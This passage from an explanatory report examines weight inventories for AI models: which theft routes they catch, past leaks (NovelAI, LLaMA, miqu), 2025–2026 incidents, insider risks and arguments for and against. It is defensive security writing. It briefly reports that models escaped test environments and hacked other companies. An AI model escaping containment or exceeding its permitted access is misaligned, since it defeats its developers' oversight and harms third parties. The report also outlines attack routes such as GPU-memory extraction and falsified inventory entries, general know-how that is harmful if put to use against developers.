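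Regular counts can also be used for model weights, and software can make them much harder to fake than a signature on a sheet. The inventory service could send a storage server a new random number, n, and request the hash H(n, file). Nobody can compute the right answer without the file, and an answer from last week's count is useless because n has changed. The first count would expose any inventory entry that has no matching copy. It would not show how many other copies exist, since anyone with an identical file could give the same answer.

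Issuing inventory entries before jobs write their files repeats the practice that went wrong at Los Alamos, because a job may request an entry and then crash before writing the file. This is another reason to mark an entry complete only once the hashes match. If a confirmed copy later seems to be missing, the team should check the record of its creation before searching every server or stopping any work.

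Two-person handling, like RAND's approval rules, suits copies that people make deliberately better than copies that software makes. The main obstacle is how quickly the copies change. Thousands of the illustrative fleet's copies can appear and disappear between one daily count and the next, whereas the disks at Los Alamos stayed in libraries between uses. The totals are of the same order, with 20,000 pieces at Los Alamos and 30,012 copies in the fleet.

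If a key package goes missing, the armed forces can stop using those keys and issue new ones, which protects later messages. Developers have no equivalent remedy for stolen weights because they can't cancel a copy, so discovering the theft at the next count may be too late to prevent the weights from being used.

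## Which thefts of weights would an inventory catch?

Developers can't cancel a stolen copy, so an inventory is most useful against thefts that it helps to prevent. It can also help a company notice a theft in progress or investigate one afterwards, but it has no effect on some thefts. The table sorts the main routes to the weights. It assumes that the company regularly compares its inventory with its systems and acts on the differences, since an inventory that nobody checks would stop none of these thefts.

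| Route to the weights | Effect of an inventory | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten checkpoint on a research server | Closes the route | The company finds the copy and deletes or guards it |
| Files left over from a finished job | Closes the route | The files have no entry, or their expiry date has passed |
| An unsecured backup | Closes the route | The company finds the backup and encrypts or deletes it |
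| An employee's extra copy on a company machine | Makes the theft easier to notice | The copy has no entry |
| A partner's copy at an undeclared site | Makes the theft easier to notice | The site isn't on the agreed list |
| A leak by someone who received the weights legitimately | Helps the investigation | The entries show who had that version |
| An intruder reading a registered copy | None | The inventory is the same before and after |
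| Weights read from a running server's memory | None | The theft creates no file on the company's systems |
| A model rebuilt from its answers | None | The thief never copies the weights |

A search can prevent the theft of a forgotten copy only if it finds the copy before a thief does, so copies on servers that the scans always miss stay exposed.

Reconciliation catches an employee's extra copy only if the copy still exists at the next scan. If an employee sends the weights straight to a private computer, there is nothing for a scan to find, so the inventory misses the theft, just as it would miss an intruder reading a registered copy.

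A partner's undeclared site is harder to detect, because the developer usually can't scan the partner's machines. Suppose a contract allows a cloud provider to run the model in two data centres, and the provider starts using a third when demand rises. If the developer runs its own key service, it will see a request from a site that isn't on its list and can refuse it. Otherwise, the developer depends on the partner to report the site.

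The inventory gives investigators a list of places to start. In the worked example with copies C1 to C6, suppose a file with the root hash 7d02… appears on a public website. Five registered copies have that hash, in release storage, at three clouds and on one evaluation server, so investigators can check those first and leave the original checkpoint for later. But if someone had made another copy without registering it, the list could lead investigators to suspect the wrong people.

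Reading memory leaves even less evidence than copying a file. Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which an attacker could read it: another customer's machine on the same infrastructure, another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network, and physical access to the server. They cite an attack called TunnelS, which uses modified drivers to extract the contents of GPU memory while the link between server and GPU is idle. The attacker runs no code on the victim's server and doesn't interrupt the model. The fleet's inventory entry would remain accurate during the attack.

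### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

NovelAI is a subscription service, run by the US company Anlatan, that generates stories and images. On 6 October 2022 it announced that someone had broken into its account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and that its source code had leaked. The model was soon circulating too. In a takedown notice to GitHub that November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The notice also listed 23 copies that other users had made of the user's repository.

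The intruder took a copy that Anlatan itself held, but it is unclear how the intruder got from the code to the model, so the case could belong at either end of the table. If someone had left the weights in or beside the code repository for convenience, an inventory could have prevented the theft, because a reviewer would have asked why they were there. If the intruder instead found a password in the code and used it to open the production storage, an inventory would have listed the stolen copy but would not have prevented the theft.

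Meta's LLaMA models leaked through a different kind of holder. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Meta gave the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. The largest of the four models had 65 billion weights. In early March 2023, within weeks of the release, someone posted a download link on the web forum 4chan. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but did not identify the leaker.

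Meta presumably had a partial inventory in its list of approved researchers. That list would not have included the copies those researchers made, for example on a university cluster shared with colleagues. If everyone received identical files, no one could tell from the leaked files whose copy they came from. Putting a different hidden mark in each recipient's files might have identified the source, but only after the leak.

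Giving the weights to fewer recipients would have helped more. If each recipient had, hypothetically, an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% with 1,000 recipients and about 10% with 100. Meta could also have kept the weights on its own machines and let researchers send their experiments there, though this would have somewhat limited the open research it wanted to encourage. It did neither. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

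The third leak involved a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. A few days later, in a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the file was "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The statistical test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also linked the leaked weights to Llama 2.

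Mensch mentioned the watermark and the employee in the same sentence of his post, but he didn't claim that the watermark led Mistral to the employee. Mistral could have learned who was responsible another way, such as from the customer. The case shows that a developer marked a copy that later leaked, but it is weak evidence that such marks identify leakers in practice.

An inventory that covered customers would have listed this customer, since Mistral had sent it the model. But Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the list of suspects may have been long. The inventory would have had the best chance of preventing the leak if it had included an expiry date. If the customer no longer needed the old model, a reminder might have led it to delete its copy, though an employee who wanted to share the file could still have kept a copy.

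Mistral could do little after the leak. Within days, another user had produced an unquantized version, which would not match the hash of the file Mistral had sent out. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model and joked that the poster "might consider attribution". According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the company appeared to have no plans to get it removed.

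In 2024, RAND counted one leading model, or arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on LLaMA and miqu. Both developers had chosen to send the weights outside the company. Neither leak is known to have involved a forgotten copy, so these cases are better evidence for limiting who receives weights than for searching for stray files.

A less serious case is Stable Diffusion, an image model from Stability AI. According to the AI Incident Database, it appeared on 4chan in 2022 before its release date. Stability AI was about to publish the weights anyway, so even a perfect inventory could only have kept them from coming out early.

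### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known security incidents at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 involved source code, training data, access to a model or attacks by the models themselves. None of the incidents described below is a publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

Mistral had a more serious breach in May 2026. According to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public incident monitor, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of code and training data and threatened to publish them unless someone bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach linked to a contaminated software development kit but said its core systems were unaffected. With an inventory from a recent scan of all 450 repositories, a company in this position could tell almost at once whether any of them held weights.

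Suno, an AI music company, also lost source code. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code that reportedly details how the company* reports that the hacker claimed to have infected an employee with a worm and obtained credentials for GitHub and cloud services. Suno confirmed the hack but called the exposed code "outdated and no longer in use", according to the music site Nialler9. Old checkpoints pose a similar risk, since a company has little reason to watch files it no longer uses. Stolen cloud credentials could also give a hacker access to a registered copy, and an inventory would not prevent that.

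In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought thousands of people in those companies probably had access. A weight inventory wouldn't list these people, because people can use a model over a network without holding a copy of its weights.

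The other case was alleged distillation. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source* (2026), also written by AI, describes Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. If this is true, those firms trained new weights on Claude's answers, and Claude's own weights never left Anthropic's systems. The same summary covers a packaging error that leaked 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A similar error could publish a small model's weights, but a frontier model is so large that somebody would probably notice.

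The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft, and one that does may not disclose it. In 2023, a hacker got into an OpenAI employee forum. According to GZERO Media, the company told its employees but not the public. The *New York Times* revealed the breach the following year. Suno also didn't notify its users of a breach. Neither incident involved a known theft of weights, but a company would have even stronger reasons to keep such a theft secret.

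The lack of public reports should lower anyone's estimate of the chance of a theft only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a thief has taken a closed frontier model, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard by now if one had. After hearing nothing, they should lower their estimate from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7), or about 26%.

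Known cases are also a biased sample. LLaMA and miqu became public because the people who took them posted them online. A state or a competitor would more likely run a stolen model privately, and investigators would then have no leaked file to compare with the inventory.

### Staff, administrators and cloud providers

An employee who is allowed to read a copy of the weights, or someone who takes over that employee's account, can steal the copy without creating any mismatch between the inventory and the company's systems. In 2022, an attacker installed a keylogger on the personal computer of a senior engineer at LastPass, which makes a password manager. With the engineer's password, the attacker opened a vault of keys and took backups of customers' data. LastPass had deliberately stored and encrypted those backups, so an inventory would presumably have included them and would not have helped.

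The purpose and expiry fields can still make some of these thefts easier to notice. In the worked example, the researcher's copy was for an evaluation that ended on 24 March. If the researcher's account reads all the shards of the same model from release storage on 2 April, the storage log records a permitted read, and only a comparison with the inventory shows that the researcher's approved work with the model had already ended. This check won't catch a thief whose job requires reading the weights every day.

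Automated agents that hold staff credentials pose the same problem and can act faster than people. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Developers should therefore give agents separate accounts with narrower permissions.

An administrator who controls both the storage and the inventory can register a stolen copy as a disaster-recovery backup at another cloud, with a plausible owner and a distant expiry date. This is worse than leaving the copy out of the inventory, because reconciliation would then find exactly what the inventory lists. The bill wouldn't reveal the copy either, because a terabyte of ordinary cloud storage costs only about $20 to $25 a month.

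Separating duties makes it harder for an administrator to add a false entry to the inventory, especially if the owner named in the entry also has to confirm the copy through a system the administrator doesn't run. An append-only log would at least show later who created the entry.

When weights are stored with a cloud provider, the developer can record only what the provider lets it observe. The developer might list "cloud A, 2,500 servers" in its inventory, but it can't see whether the provider has saved an image of a server's disk or read the server's memory. Jain and colleagues point out that developers can't audit the infrastructure operators or the other customers who share the hardware. Contracts can require a provider to declare its copies, but a dishonest employee who steals the weights won't declare the stolen copy.

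A provider has strong commercial reasons not to steal its customers' weights, so a rogue employee or an intruder seems the more likely thief. Encryption with a key that the developer controls protects the stored files from both. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights in use, but Jain and colleagues warn that it has to cover every machine involved. A single server or accelerator without it can expose the weights. The inventory could record whether each group of servers has this protection turned on, and the developer could refuse to send weights to any group without it.

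### The case for and against inventories

The best argument for an inventory is that security controls can't reliably protect a copy nobody knows about. A security team chooses which folders to restrict, which storage to log and which connections to limit, so a checkpoint left elsewhere is protected only by luck.

This argument is slightly overstated, because some controls protect every file they cover. Disk encryption can cover every server in a company, and a limit on a building's outside connections applies to forgotten copies there as well as known ones. A developer that keeps all its research inside such a boundary may need an inventory less. But it must still know that no copy is outside the boundary, on a laptop, in an old backup or at a former partner. That requires searching for copies and comparing them with a list, which is most of the work of keeping an inventory.

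A sceptic could answer that capable attackers don't need forgotten copies. The production copy is the newest and most valuable, its location is the easiest to guess, and hundreds of servers may be running it. An attacker who can break into that system has no reason to look for last year's checkpoint, so the inventory would protect copies that capable attackers don't try to steal.

How much this matters depends on the company's other defences. Suppose a forgotten copy has a 10% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the main copy. (These figures are also invented.)

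| Annual risk to the main copy | Total risk with the forgotten copy | Total risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 20% |
| 1% | 11% | 1% |

An inventory becomes more valuable as a company's other defences improve. If the main copy is badly protected, the sceptic is largely right, and the company should improve that protection first. Once the main copy is well guarded, the forgotten copy accounts for most of the risk, and finding it reduces that risk more than any further work on the main one. The experts RAND consulted also gave state attackers a better chance than weaker ones of exploiting additional copies, which counts against the idea that only careless thieves look for them. However, a state able to break into the main system could still take the weights from there.

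The other serious objection is that a list that looks complete creates false confidence. An executive who sees a report of 41 copies, all encrypted and with named owners, may conclude that the weights are safe and spend less on monitoring staff or protecting running servers, even though the report would not show whether an intruder had read one of the copies.

In the second row of the table, managers' carelessness would have to raise the risk to the main copy from 1% to about 11% to cancel out the company's gain. In the first row, an increase from 20% to 28% would be enough. False confidence is therefore most dangerous at companies with weak defences, which may also be the most tempted to treat a tidy list as proof of security.

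A company can reduce this danger by reporting the inventory's errors along with its totals. For example, it might report that it has 41 registered copies, and that its last scan reached 80% of storage and found six unregistered copies. Readers are much less likely to mistake that for an assurance that the weights are safe, and it gives managers a reason to pay for the next search. A company that reports no unregistered copies month after month should test its scanner by hiding a harmless model file on a server and checking whether the scanner finds it.
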